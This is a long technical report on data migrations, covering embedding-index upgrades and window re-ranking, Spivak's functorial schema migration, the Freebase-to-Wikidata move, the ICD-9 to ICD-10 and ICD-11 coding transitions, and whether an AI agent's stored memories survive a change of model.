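For a million documents and 6,980 queries, the bound is 29.5% with windows of 50 documents and 16.0% with windows of 25. Actual recomputation equals the bound only if every document is equally likely to appear in a window. In practice, some documents appear in many windows, and the system recomputes each of them only once.

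The old index alone is enough to estimate the amount of recomputation more exactly. Zhao and colleagues ran all 6,980 questions through it and counted the different documents that came up. Depending on the old model, these made up 25.4–26.5% of the collection for windows of 50 and 14.5–15.0% for windows of 25. The count took less than three minutes per model and required no new vectors. Their theorem doesn't quite require these counts to fall below the bound, as they write that it does, because it is about random arrivals, some of which repeat, while the count includes each question once. Without any overlap, the 6,980 windows would have covered 34.9% of the collection, but real windows overlap a good deal, so the counts were lower.

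Window re-ranking saves almost no encoding when there are about as many queries as documents. The code collection had 43,730 queries for 45,773 functions, and windows of 25 reached all but 12 of the functions. Window re-ranking also makes users wait. At a depth of 50, the system had to encode an average of about 37 documents per query before it could answer. Encoding a full window of 50 took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card, depending on the model, and up to two thirds of a second more if the card was busy with a background batch.

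### Choosing in advance

Zhao and colleagues turned these results into a procedure that an operator can follow before a migration:

- If the new model's recall is no more than 0.005 above the old model's, do an ordinary rebuild or skip the upgrade.
- Consider an adapter only if it beats the old model by more than 0.005.
- Otherwise use the smallest window, deeper than ten, that loses at most 0.01 of the new model's recall and keeps more than 0.005 of the improvement. If no window does, or if the windows would cover at least 99% of the collection anyway, rebuild.

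A window of ten is useless here because reordering ten results doesn't change which documents are in the top ten. For translation from MiniLM to bge-base, the procedure gave a window of 25, with a predicted loss of 0.0094 and 14.9% of the collection to compute again. The measured loss was 0.0102, just over the limit. The recommended margin is now 0.006, which would have led to a window of 50.

The procedure's choice of strategy matched the winner on 12 of the 13 main pairs, but the procedure was written after those results existed, and always using window re-ranking would have been right on nine. On the thirteenth pair, adding keyword results to the window won only because its advantage in recall exceeded the limit for a tie by 0.000086, although it had by then encoded 86% of the collection, compared with 26% for the alternative.

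The test on Natural Questions was fairer because Zhao and colleagues committed to a plan before running anything. They correctly predicted the winning strategy for 10 of 11 pairs and the exact cost of all six windows they proposed, but their quality estimates were close enough for only four of the six. The planned strategy also won in 32 of another 36 runs on MS MARCO, in which a few questions made up much of the traffic.

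### From one million passages to 8.8 million

The million passages were a sample from a collection of 8,841,823. Zhao and colleagues recorded their predictions, then encoded the full collection for three of the pairs. Their predictions about the amount of computation held. With windows of 50, the same questions reached only about a quarter more documents in the full collection than in the sample, so the share reached fell from about 26% to 3.75%, just under the bound of 3.87% for a collection of that size.

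The quality figures from the sample didn't hold for the full collection. The researchers had predicted that neither the new model's advantage nor the loss from using a window would be smaller in the full collection, but both were smaller for the upgrade from bge-small to bge-base, where the advantage fell from 0.0154 to 0.0099. For MiniLM to bge-small, the advantage rose from 0.0317 to 0.0545. For MiniLM to bge-base, the loss from a window of 25 more than doubled, from 0.0094 to 0.0223, so an operator who relied on the sample would have chosen a window that was much too shallow. Once the researchers measured quality on the full collection, their predictions for the actual runs held on all three pairs. A trial on a subset can therefore mislead an operator about whether the upgrade is worth doing, even when its cost estimate is sound.

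### Indexes with two kinds of vector

Rebuilding the index in a separate collection avoids mixing old and new vectors, whose mismatched similarity scores can severely damage search results. In *RELAY*, Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026) studied searches for images by caption. With one method, the correct image came first for 61.3% of captions before any images were re-encoded, 13.8% after the first tenth were, and 72.3% at the end. The re-encoded tenth had higher scores, so its images outranked correct images that still had old vectors. Rescaling each group's scores separately, without changing any vectors, raised the 13.8% to 61.4%.

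This problem doesn't seem limited to one method. In *PoTAS*'s tests, merging the two groups by their raw scores gave worse average results than the old model until at least 70% of the collection had new vectors. Matching only the highest scores in each group, which determine what comes first, removed most of the problem. With some further training of the adapter, average results were better than the old model's from the start.

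The image results are also more favorable to translation than those of Zhao and colleagues. Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026), in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, found that a Procrustes rotation alone often failed to beat the old model, as it did on text. Blending the rotated new query with the old model's query beat the old model in most of their tests, but this requires running both models on every query.

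Wang and colleagues trained a new query model directly against the stored vectors. It beat the old system by 8.7 to 10.2 percentage points before they re-encoded any images. This is a much larger change than adding an adapter, and the training captions came from the same two benchmarks as the test. In one of their three upgrades, the old and new systems start from the same base model, so the gain there comes from the extra training. Still, the experiment shows that old vectors can give better results with new queries than with the old ones.

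In a large company, retraining the models that use the embeddings may take longer than computing the embeddings again. Vejendla roughly estimates that encoding a billion items takes three to six weeks on one GPU, or about a day on forty. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a production system in which retiring an old version of the embeddings takes months or even quarters, because other models take those embeddings as input and their owners have to retrain them. The engineers added a matrix that converts new embeddings into the previous version's format. They found no loss in live tests against the old version, which shows only that the conversion maintained existing performance.

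### When the documents or the old model are gone

All of the good results for rebuilds and window re-ranking depend on having the source documents. DataStax says in *Migrate to a new embedding model for a table (HTTP)* that its procedure works only if customers stored the original text or can get it from somewhere else. In its guide to AI agent memories, *Migrate to a new embedding model*, Neo4j asks for the source text of every vector the customer wants to preserve. Ricci and colleagues list privacy rules, storage limits and retention policies as reasons an operator might no longer have the source text.

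The operator doesn't always choose when to change models either. In *Updating projects and metadata with a new embedding model after upgrading*, IBM told users of one product that version 2.4 came with a different embedding model and that they had to reprocess their existing data. In *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*, Google set 14 January 2026 as the end date for text-embedding-004 in that API. The following month, a developer posted *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* on Google's forum, asking whether the models were gone. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists a later end date for text-embedding-004 on its cloud platform, 1 April 2027.

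A shutdown like this changes the comparison that counted against adapters. Zhao and colleagues assume that the old model keeps answering queries during the migration, which both the rebuild and plain window re-ranking require. If nobody can run the old model, the alternatives to an adapter with a recall of 0.56 are keyword search or no search. An operator who has the documents can use the adapter until the re-encoding is finished.

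An operator who has lost the documents can only convert the stored vectors. Wang and colleagues tested a learned converter on their image collections. It achieved between 47% and 85% of the improvement from re-encoding with a jointly trained model, and it had the same advantage of training on similar captions. The 47% was for the change from CLIP to Qwen, which belong to different model families. In that test, the correct image came first for 50.1% of captions with the old system, 61.0% with converted vectors and 73.2% after re-encoding.

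## What happened when large knowledge bases changed their categories?

Databases and medical coding systems name and define each category, unlike a vector index, which encodes its categories in lists of numbers. People can therefore write a translation map by hand and check every line. Two large projects show how well this works. From 2014, Google offered the contents of its knowledge base, Freebase, to Wikidata, and in October 2015 American hospitals and doctors replaced their diagnosis codes almost overnight.

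### Three ways to move a table

A database's *schema* declares its tables, their columns and the links between them. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) treats a schema as a diagram in which each table is a point and each column is an arrow from its table to the table of the column's possible values. A translation $F$ from an old schema to a new one sends each old table to a new table, and each old column to a new column or chain of columns. $F$ determines three standard ways to move the data. According to the textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), essentially all useful migrations are combinations of these three.

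For example, a clinic might have a table of 2 doctors and a table of 3 patients, which its new schema replaces with a single table of persons. $F$ maps both old tables to "Person".

- *Pushing forward by union* puts the rows of both old tables into the new one, which gives $2+3=5$ persons.
- *Pushing forward by combination* makes a row for every pair of one doctor and one patient, which gives $2\times 3=6$ rows.
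- *Pulling back* goes the other way, from the new schema to the old. Each old table receives a copy of the new table that $F$ sends it to.

The union is the sensible choice here because each of the six pairs represents a possible appointment rather than a person. Now suppose the clinic wants to undo the merger and pulls the 5 persons back. $F$ sends both old tables to "Person", so each old table receives all 5 rows. The clinic now has ten rows instead of five, and its three patients appear in the table of doctors. Pulling back can't separate patients from doctors because the merged table has no column for who was a doctor.

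The union and the combination may look like two arbitrary choices among many, but Spivak defines them as the left and right *adjoints* of pulling back, and a count shows what that means. Take any other list of $n$ persons. There are $n^5$ ways to assign each row of the union to someone on the list. Pulling the list back gives one copy for doctors and one for patients, and there are $n^2\cdot n^3$ ways to assign the old rows to those copies. For the combination, the assignments run from the list to the tables. Both pairs of counts agree:

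$$n^5=n^2\cdot n^3,\qquad 6^n=2^n\cdot 3^n.$$

Only a table of 5 rows satisfies the first equation for every $n$, and only a table of 6 rows satisfies the second.

Real tables usually share some columns, and combining them then keeps only the pairs of rows that agree on those columns. Database programmers call this a join. In Spivak's example, one table has the names and social security numbers of three people, and another has the names and salaries of four. The join gives a complete row to each of the two people in both tables, Sue Smith and Alice Jones, and drops the other three. The union keeps all five people, but it has seven rows because it lists Sue and Alice twice.

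The union also has gaps, because nobody recorded a salary for Bob Smith. Spivak's method puts a placeholder in the cell, "T1-001.Salary", which stands for one particular unknown number. A zero would be false, and a blank would be accurate but less useful, since an editor couldn't use blanks to record that two unknown salaries are equal. With placeholders, an editor who learns that Bob and a colleague earn the same can set their placeholders equal and fill in the amount later.

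A schema can also declare rules that its data must obey. In another of Spivak's examples, a landline's area code corresponds to the region where the telephone is, but this fails for mobile phones because people carry them elsewhere. A valid translation must preserve every declared rule, so it can't map landlines to a general table of telephones that lacks the area code rule. The conflict appears before anyone moves any data. If nobody had declared the rule, a program that locates telephones by area code would start giving wrong answers.

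Spivak notes that round trips in both directions restore the data only if the two schemas are equivalent. In the salary example, two extra columns make them equivalent by linking each person's row in one table to the same person's row in the other. The clinic could similarly add a column recording which table each person came from, which would be enough to sort the 5 rows back into 2 and 3.

### From Freebase to Wikidata

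Spivak's method starts after someone has decided which old table corresponds to which new one. For Freebase, making that decision was a large project. Metaweb opened Freebase in 2007 as a public collection of structured facts, and Google bought the company in 2010. Wikidata, a similar collection hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, opened in 2012 and grew quickly. In December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase and help move its contents to Wikidata. Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016) describe this work, which they did at Google and Wikimedia, in *From Freebase to Wikidata*.

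The team matched Freebase's *topics*, the things it describes, to Wikidata's items mainly through Wikipedia, which both projects had used as a starting point. Google already had a list covering 1.15 million topics, which paired a topic with an item if they shared at least two links to Wikipedia articles. A list from Samsung required only one shared link, which raised the number to 4.4 million but also produced more wrong pairs. The two lists disagreed on 6,000 topics, and for those the team used Google's pairs. Identifiers from other databases, such as the music catalogue MusicBrainz, added 84,000 pairs, and Google's Knowledge Graph added about 100,000. In total, the team matched 4.56 million topics, or 9.5% of Freebase's 48 million.

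This was a combination in the clinic's terms, because it matched entries that agreed on something both sides had recorded. A union would have given Wikidata a second entry for Barack Obama and for everything else it already described.

Many of the other topics had no counterpart. More than 22 million of them were music recordings, musical works and book numbers, most of which fall outside Wikidata's rules for what can have an item. The team left them unmatched. The matched topics had an average of 13.9 facts each, compared with 5.7 for the rest.

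Matching properties, such as "place of birth", required human judgement. Freebase had about 37,700 properties and Wikidata about 1,800, and the team and Wikidata's volunteers matched around 360 by hand. Some differed in structure as well as name. Freebase represented Obama's presidency as a separate object, with facts for the office, the start date and so on. Wikidata has one statement, that Obama held the position of president, with the dates attached. For each kind of Freebase object like this, someone had to decide which fact should become the main statement.

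Other facts lacked details that Wikidata includes. Wikidata stores each date's calendar, but Freebase didn't record whether early dates were Julian or Gregorian, so the team removed every date before 1920 that was more exact than a year. The team was less cautious with quantities. Freebase didn't record how precise they were, and the team assumed they were all exact, though the original editors may never have claimed that. Freebase's "parents" property became "father" or "mother" according to the parent's gender. But Freebase also counted step-parents, so a stepfather could be recorded as a father.

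Pellissier Tanon and colleagues found the two communities' disagreement about what a fact needs harder to deal with than the differences in structure. Freebase stored facts, while Wikidata stores claims, preferably with a source for each, and accepts claims that contradict one another. Freebase had seldom kept its sources, so the team searched for new ones with Knowledge Vault, a Google project that extracts facts from web pages. The pages usually stated the fact, and the fact was usually right. But many of the pages were social network profiles, shop reviews or file-sharing sites, which Wikidata doesn't accept as references.

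Freebase also contained plain errors, such as classing the city of Boston as a person. Wikidata's volunteers decided its quality was too low for a direct import, so the team built the Primary Sources Tool, which shows an editor a proposed statement and its source and lets the editor approve or reject them with a click.

| Stage of the migration | Number |
|---|---|
| Facts in Freebase's last release | 2,997 million |
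| Without labels, identifiers, types, descriptions and licensing problems | 442 million |
| Facts about matched topics | 64 million |
| Facts that the team could convert | 31 million |
| Resulting statements that were new to Wikidata | 14 million |
| Decisions by editors up to January 2016 | about 90,000 |

Comparing 14 million with 3 billion exaggerates the loss. Freebase stored many facts in both directions, so a person's place of birth also appeared in a list of people born in that place. Freebase also needed more than six facts to record a presidency that Wikidata expresses in one statement. The team estimated that the 66 million statements in Wikidata in August 2015 would have made 110 million facts in Freebase's format.

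The last row shows how little human review covered. Even if the hundred or so editors had approved everything they saw, they would have accepted about 0.6% of the statements waiting for them. The team had more success with the 1.6 million facts that people had already checked in Freebase. It could convert about nine in ten of those that concerned matched topics, compared with roughly a quarter of all facts about matched topics. It began to upload the simplest ones, such as dates of birth, automatically. The earlier checks provided some evidence that the facts were correct and saved the volunteers from repeating the work.

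### Two tables for one translation

Doctors and hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. Researchers use the codes to track disease, and American insurers use them to decide what to pay. On 1 October 2015, the United States replaced ICD-9-CM, its version of the ninth revision, with ICD-10-CM, its version of the tenth. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,500 to about 69,800, according to *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* (Niyirora, 2021).

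Federal agencies published two conversion tables, one from old codes to new and one from new to old. Each line has a five-digit flag that shows whether the match is exact or approximate and whether several new codes must be used together to express one old code.

The forward and backward tables differ in more than direction. Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018), in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, report that the forward table maps to only 24% of the new codes, and the backward table to only 70% of the old ones. One reason is that many new codes require details the old ones lack. For example, new pregnancy codes end in 1, 2 or 3 for the trimester, or in 9 if it is unspecified, so an old code that doesn't give the trimester can only map to a code ending in 9.

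Niyirora measures this difficulty in bits. If an old code has $m$ equally likely candidates in the new system, the uncertainty is $\log_2 m$, so one candidate gives 0 bits and eight give 3. The old code for placing an electrode in a vein of the heart has eight. Among diagnosis codes with at least one match, the average was 0.33 bits from old to new and 0.12 from new to old, and at least three quarters of the old codes had only one candidate. For procedure codes, the averages were 2.74 and 0.13. The most ambiguous old procedure code had nearly 1,200 candidates.

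Caskey and colleagues sorted the codes into five types. They applied the scheme to bills that internal medicine specialists sent in 2010 to Illinois Medicaid, part of the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Type | What happens to the old code | Share of codes | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | It has an equivalent new code | 34% | 35% |
| Class to subclass | It splits into several new codes | 26% | 27% |
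| Subclass to class | It merges with others into one new code | 12% | 15% |
| Convoluted | It belongs to a tangle of old and new codes | 25% | 22% |
| No transition | It has no new code | 2% | 1% |

In a convoluted case, old code A might map forward to new code X, X might map back to old code B, and B might map forward to new code Y. A record converted from A to the new codes and back then returns as B, a different diagnosis. The share of such codes ranges from under 10% in haematology to over 60% in obstetrics. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Boyd and colleagues of 24,008 billing diagnoses from the same Illinois data, which found that 36% of the mappings were convoluted. For procedures the figure was 55%.

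A complicated mapping can still preserve the medical meaning, and a simple one can lose it. To check, four doctors on Caskey's team compared 295 old codes with their translations. They judged 56% of the translations consistent with the original and found three kinds of fault in the others:

- *Lost information* (12%). "Angina decubitus", chest pain that comes on when the patient lies down, becomes "other forms of angina pectoris".
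- *Overlapping categories* (18%). "Other and unspecified hyperlipidemia", a diagnosis of high blood fats, leads to both "hyperlipidemia, unspecified" and "other hyperlipidemia", and a practising doctor can't see the difference.
- *Inconsistent meaning* (13%). Pain in multiple joints becomes pain in one unspecified joint.

These shares would probably be lower for the whole system, because the team had picked codes that were either convoluted and common or among the most heavily used. The doctors also disagreed a good deal at first about whether translations were faithful, even with both definitions in front of them. Their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.89 only after they had discussed every difference. Most of the disputes were about what the codes meant clinically.

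### When a new code looks like a new disease

Public health agencies watch for sudden changes in how often doctors diagnose a disease. Mainor and colleagues, whose study Kusnoor and colleagues review, found several such changes in the last quarter of 2015 in hospital records from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. They ranged from a drop of 8.9% for irregular heartbeat to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses.

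A graph of recorded diagnoses can't show by itself whether more people were ill. Let $D$ be the true number of cases, and let $s$ be the number of cases a coding system records for each true one. Then

$$\frac{\text{recorded after}}{\text{recorded before}}=\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}.$$

If the old codes captured 80% of cases and the new ones captured 88.7%, the recorded number of cases would rise by 10.9% even if nobody's health changed. A real 10.9% increase in illness, with $s$ constant, would produce the same graph. A researcher studying a treatment or law introduced that autumn could easily attribute the rise to it.

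The change in coding is the more likely explanation. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* followed an average of 22 million insured people a month from 2010 to 2017. In October 2015, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes, while the number of people, their average age and their types of insurance stayed almost the same. When the researchers grouped diagnoses into the broad chapters of the WHO's classification, they found no large changes. A code that moves between two narrow categories often stays in the same chapter, so the chapter totals don't show the disruption.

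Opioids are a harder case because the problem was already growing. *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays Shifted After the US Transitioned to ICD-10-CM* found that hospital stays with an opioid-related diagnosis had been rising by an average of 5.0% a quarter. They rose by 14.1% at the switch and by 3.5% a quarter afterwards. Stays for harmful effects of opioids in medical treatment rose by 63.2% at the switch, while those for abuse fell by 21.1% and those for poisoning by 12.4%. These opposite changes suggest that coders were giving similar patients different labels than before. But the total also rose, and the study suggests that the new codes may capture stays that the old ones missed. If so, adjusting the new figures down to fit the old trend would make them less complete.

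Conversion tables can cause a sudden change in recorded rates. In *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, seven of eight groups of mental disorders kept similar rates across the switch. The eighth, psychosis outside the schizophrenia spectrum, fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000. The proposed cause is the forward and backward conversion tables that software companies had built into doctors' record systems. The Medicare study found a rise in psychoses at the same date. It covered different patients and defined psychosis differently, so the two results don't contradict each other, but no single correction could fix both datasets.

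In a sample of a million patients of the Veterans Affairs health system, rates for 34 chronic conditions stayed largely consistent after the codes changed, with exceptions that included arthritis and Alzheimer's disease. Kusnoor and colleagues found that researchers had generally not established whether a given jump in rates came from the mapping, coders' mistakes or the new definitions. The first year's data are particularly hard to interpret because the federal insurance agency, to ease the change, promised not to reject claims for lack of detail for the first twelve months. Caskey and colleagues expect the precision of that year's codes to vary widely.

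### The same deaths in two systems

The equation has two unknown ratios, so nobody can solve it from the recorded totals alone. Coding the same cases under both systems removes one of them, because the cases are identical and $D_{\text{after}}/D_{\text{before}}$ is therefore 1. Statisticians call the remaining ratio the *comparability ratio*:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases assigned to the disease by the new system}}{\text{cases assigned to it by the old system}}.$$

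The United States began classifying causes of death under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999. Kusnoor and colleagues report that Anderson and colleagues used death certificates from 1996 to compare the old and new systems on 1.85 million deaths, 80% of the national total. The five leading causes stayed the same. Influenza and pneumonia, which had ranked sixth, swapped places with diabetes. Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten at number eight, and chronic liver disease dropped out. Both rankings covered the same deaths, so the differences could only come from the classification.

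The ratio also prevented a false alarm about maternal deaths. Recorded deaths rose by 13% between 1998 and 1999, partly because the new rules counted more indirect deaths as maternal. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the 1999 figure by the ratio, $C$. If $C$ were 1.10, for example, the real increase would be $1.13/1.10-1$, or about 2.7%. With the actual ratio, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

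This method depends on the source evidence, so the coders needed the certificates. Old totals would have been useless, and old codes alone would have given only what a conversion table gives. The method is equivalent to re-encoding documents for a search index, but applied to a large sample instead of the whole collection.

When no sample has been coded under both versions, analysts have to look for breaks in the trend. *Transitions between versions of the International Classification of Diseases* does this for 16 chronic conditions in Manitoba, Canada, over 45 years and three versions of the ICD. It uses control charts, which signal when the fitted trend moves outside set limits. A signal dates the break but can't distinguish a change of codes from a simultaneous change in health.

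### The move to ICD-11

The next change, to the eleventh revision, is under way. The World Health Organization adopted it in 2019 and recommended it for use from January 2022. *ICD-11 and diabetes* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes its uptake by countries as slow and uneven. By May 2024, 72 countries had begun to implement it and 50 were running or expanding pilots. Brazil aims for nationwide use in 2027, Japan plans to use it for causes of death from the same year, and Australia and Korea are aiming for 2031. Countries will therefore report in different systems for years, and anyone comparing their data will need to translate between the two systems.

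How much a translation can cover depends on what counts as a match. An automatic comparison of national versions of ICD-10 with ICD-11 matched 84% of Canada's codes, 79% of Australia's and 56% of the American ones. Fung and colleagues also allowed combinations of ICD-11 codes, and could fully represent nearly 90% of the American codes. Combining codes this way is called *postcoordination*. For instance, a coder can link the code for an eye disease to the code for the type of diabetes that caused it, and add the side of the body. This is flexible but slow. In a pilot at a hospital in western China, 41% of codes needed postcoordination, and some cases took as many as eight codes. The medical records there often lacked the details needed for ICD-11 coding.

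Many health systems will use *dual coding* during the change, with coders entering both an ICD-10 and an ICD-11 code for each case. This provides comparability ratios, as the 1996 death certificates did, but adds work for every record. It also relies on coders applying each system consistently. In a Korean field trial with 172 cases and 815 lines of codes, agreement on the ICD-11 code was only 34.2%, and 22.9% where the code needed postcoordination. When coders disagree this often, the difference between a patient's old and new codes may depend on who did the coding. Random disagreements partly cancel out in national totals, but not in a single patient's record. A dual-coded sample therefore needs at least two coders for each system, so that analysts can subtract the disagreement between coders from the difference between the systems.

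ICD-11 also separates a condition's identity from the category used to count it in statistics. Every condition has a permanent identifier, but several conditions can share one statistical code. For example, a slow form of type 1 diabetes that starts in adulthood has its own identifier but shares the single code for type 1 diabetes. If a later revision makes that form a separate category, a hospital that stored the identifiers can find its old cases directly. Zhou and colleagues warn that ordinary insurance and administrative data may not include the identifiers.

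### Old codes, sources and gaps

The easiest safeguard in both migrations was to keep the old code. Wikidata items can include a Freebase identifier, which leads back to the original topic in Freebase's last public release. In medicine, researchers can leave old records as they are and translate their search terms instead. The Sentinel Initiative monitors drug safety for the US Food and Drug Administration. Its *Sentinel Modular Program Report* looked for strokes, heart attacks and angioedema (a type of swelling) before and after the switch. The analysts used the conversion tables to find the new codes for each condition, once with the forward table alone and once with both tables. If a mapping turns out to be wrong, they can correct the list of codes and run the search again. A hospital that has overwritten its old codes can't undo the mistake so easily, because the table may have merged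 two different diagnoses into one new code.

Recording where an item came from also makes errors easier to trace. The Primary Sources Tool stored the dataset and upload each statement came from, so an editor who found a systematic error could identify everything else in the same batch. Caskey and colleagues similarly ask researchers whose future studies span the change to describe exactly how they mapped the codes.

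The case for leaving items without a counterpart unmapped is less clear. Caskey and colleagues call codes with no translation troubling, because nobody can follow those diagnoses across the switch. But a forced match can be worse. Someone counting patients with pain in several joints will notice if that category disappears, but may not notice if its patients are recoded as having pain in one unspecified joint. Leaving an item unmapped does little damage as long as the old record survives. Freebase's unmatched recordings are still in its last release, so anyone who wants them can try again with a better method. Nobody has run either migration both with and without these precautions. Coding a sample twice has the best evidence behind it, because it measures the size of the error.

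Coders can sometimes reclassify an old record in more detail if it includes the evidence behind the original code. ICD-10 put prediabetes, a state of raised blood sugar short of diabetes, under "abnormal glucose tolerance test". ICD-11 recognises it as a condition and divides it into two forms, impaired fasting glucose and impaired glucose tolerance, which carry different risks. The old code doesn't show which form a patient had, but a coder can often tell if the hospital kept the laboratory results, because a fasting blood test detects the first and a test after a sugary drink detects the second. ICD-11 also distinguishes inherited forms of diabetes by gene, but coders usually can't identify these from old files because most contain no genetic test.

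## Do an AI agent's notes and learned preferences survive a change of model?

A language model writes an AI agent's records in ordinary words, so they have no published definitions like the ones a hospital still has for its old diagnosis codes after changing them. The model remembers nothing between conversations, so the surrounding software saves material from each one and later puts relevant parts into the model's input. Developers usually keep this material when they replace the model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) even defines the agent as its stored identity, memory and code, with the model as a replaceable part. By that definition, an agent survives every upgrade, but the new model may still interpret the agent's notes differently.

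### What a new model inherits

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a large survey, distinguishes memory held as text, in a network's parameters and in its internal states. Text is the easiest to hand to a different model, but agents differ in how much of the original text they keep. *MemCut* (2026) describes three designs: MemoryBank keeps the raw conversation under daily summaries, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as narratives, and LightMem consolidates its summaries without the raw text. Personal assistants depend most on facts about the user, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). *Memory-R2* (2026) gives one system's prompt for extracting preferences, personal details and plans as separate facts, each tagged with the conversation turn it came from.

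| Stored item | What the new model inherits | What it must reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Everything the user and the old model wrote | The whole conversation, at the cost of reading it again |
| Summary | The old model's selection and wording | Vague words, and gaps that don't show |
| Extracted fact | One short claim, sometimes with a link to its source | How widely the claim applies and for how long |
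| Standing instruction | A rule to follow in every conversation | Which situations the rule was meant for |
| Search key | Keywords, or a vector from an embedding model | Nothing, unless the embedding model changes too and the old vectors stop matching |

### "User prefers short answers"

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to change a flight. The model replies with 500 words, half of them general travel advice, and the user answers, "Too long. I'm boarding, just tell me which button." The software stores the note "user prefers short answers". Six months later, the developer installs a more capable model, and the same user asks it to check a rental contract. The new model finds eleven problems, reads the note, and reports only the worst two, in three sentences.

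The note is unchanged, but "short" meant shorter than the old model's answers, which were full of padding. Cutting those answers removed almost nothing the user needed, whereas cutting the new model's answer hides nine real problems. The user never chose a short answer over a complete one, because they never faced that choice with the old model. The note also doesn't mention that the user was boarding a plane.

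If the note has a link to its source, the new model can reread the exchange and replace the note with a more careful one: "While boarding a flight, the user called a 500-word answer too long and asked for just the step." Like eBird's practice with the whimbrel, this records no more than the evidence supports. The new note makes it clear that the right length for a contract review is still an open question, so the model can ask the user, or give the two worst problems and offer the rest. With only the original note, the model can't tell a lasting preference from a remark made in a hurry.

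Software can make such a misreading worse by presenting a note as an order. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested an agent on requests that didn't mention the relevant memories. When the software put the retrieved memories under a heading that called them standing instructions still in force, the agent met 18 of 19 scored requirements, up from 10 of 19. With a plain summary of the same memories, it met 8 of 20. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the heading makes an agent much more likely to act on what it remembers. That helps when the note is right, but it would also have made the three-sentence contract review more likely.

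### Memories that go out of date

A note can also become wrong because the user's life changes. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one of them, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers buried both remarks in up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated conversation, and then tested each system in three ways:

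- A direct question: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- A request with a false assumption: since the user rides every day, write a maintenance plan for the bike.
- An ordinary request that mentions neither remark: suggest how to commute this week.

Half the scenarios change the fact recorded in the old memory, such as the city where the user lives. The other half change something else that affects it, as the broken leg affects the commute. The table gives the average success rate over both halves.

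| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The difference between the columns is the more lasting result. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it, but went along with the same memory in most requests that assumed it was still true.

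LightMem often found the newer remark but still answered wrongly. Its search brought up the remark for 77.5% of the direct questions and the same share of the requests with a false assumption. When it did, 56% of the answers to the direct questions and 99% of the answers to the requests were wrong. When new information arrived, LightMem usually found the affected old entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built, checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. This checking produced most of the improvement on false assumptions. On ordinary requests, CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full history.

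Some of the scenarios are open to dispute. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions a bark scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that they no longer live in Portland, but a real user might be on holiday. Deleting an outdated memory can also be a mistake, as in the broken leg example, because the leg will heal and the user may still like cycling.

### One model's notes in another model's hands

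*STALE* changes the facts and keeps the model fixed. Goyal and Ray (2026) did the reverse in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. They wrote 48 artificial work histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned every history into notes and into records with a fixed schema, such as "project A, deadline, value". Each model then answered questions from its own notes and records and from the other model's. For comparison, both also answered from the full transcript and from passages retrieved by search.

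| Memory | Llama, own store | Llama, Qwen's store | Qwen, own store | Qwen, Llama's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-schema records | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | same | 91.1% | same |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5% | same | 56.5% | same |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did worse with Llama's. Goyal and Ray had planned to average the two directions, which would have suggested that changing models does no harm. The difference came mostly from what the notes contained. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's retained 64.5%, although Llama's were longer. Goyal and Ray traced about 80% of the notes' lost accuracy to the writing stage by supplying the correct note, and then the original event. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style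 didn't help, though they tried this only in part.

Repair also depended on having the original transcript. A model working only from the old notes never restored accuracy to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the transcript, Qwen reached that level for 34 of 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama didn't reach it for any of them because it hit its output limit before finishing.

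The fixed-schema records beat even the full transcript, but Goyal and Ray designed the schema around the kinds of event in their histories, and the questions were about those same events. A deadline meant the same thing to both models throughout. The experiment therefore shows that structured records survive a change of model when the categories stay the same. It doesn't show that an agent can safely discard its conversations, because it didn't test what happens when someone later needs a distinction that the schema lacks.

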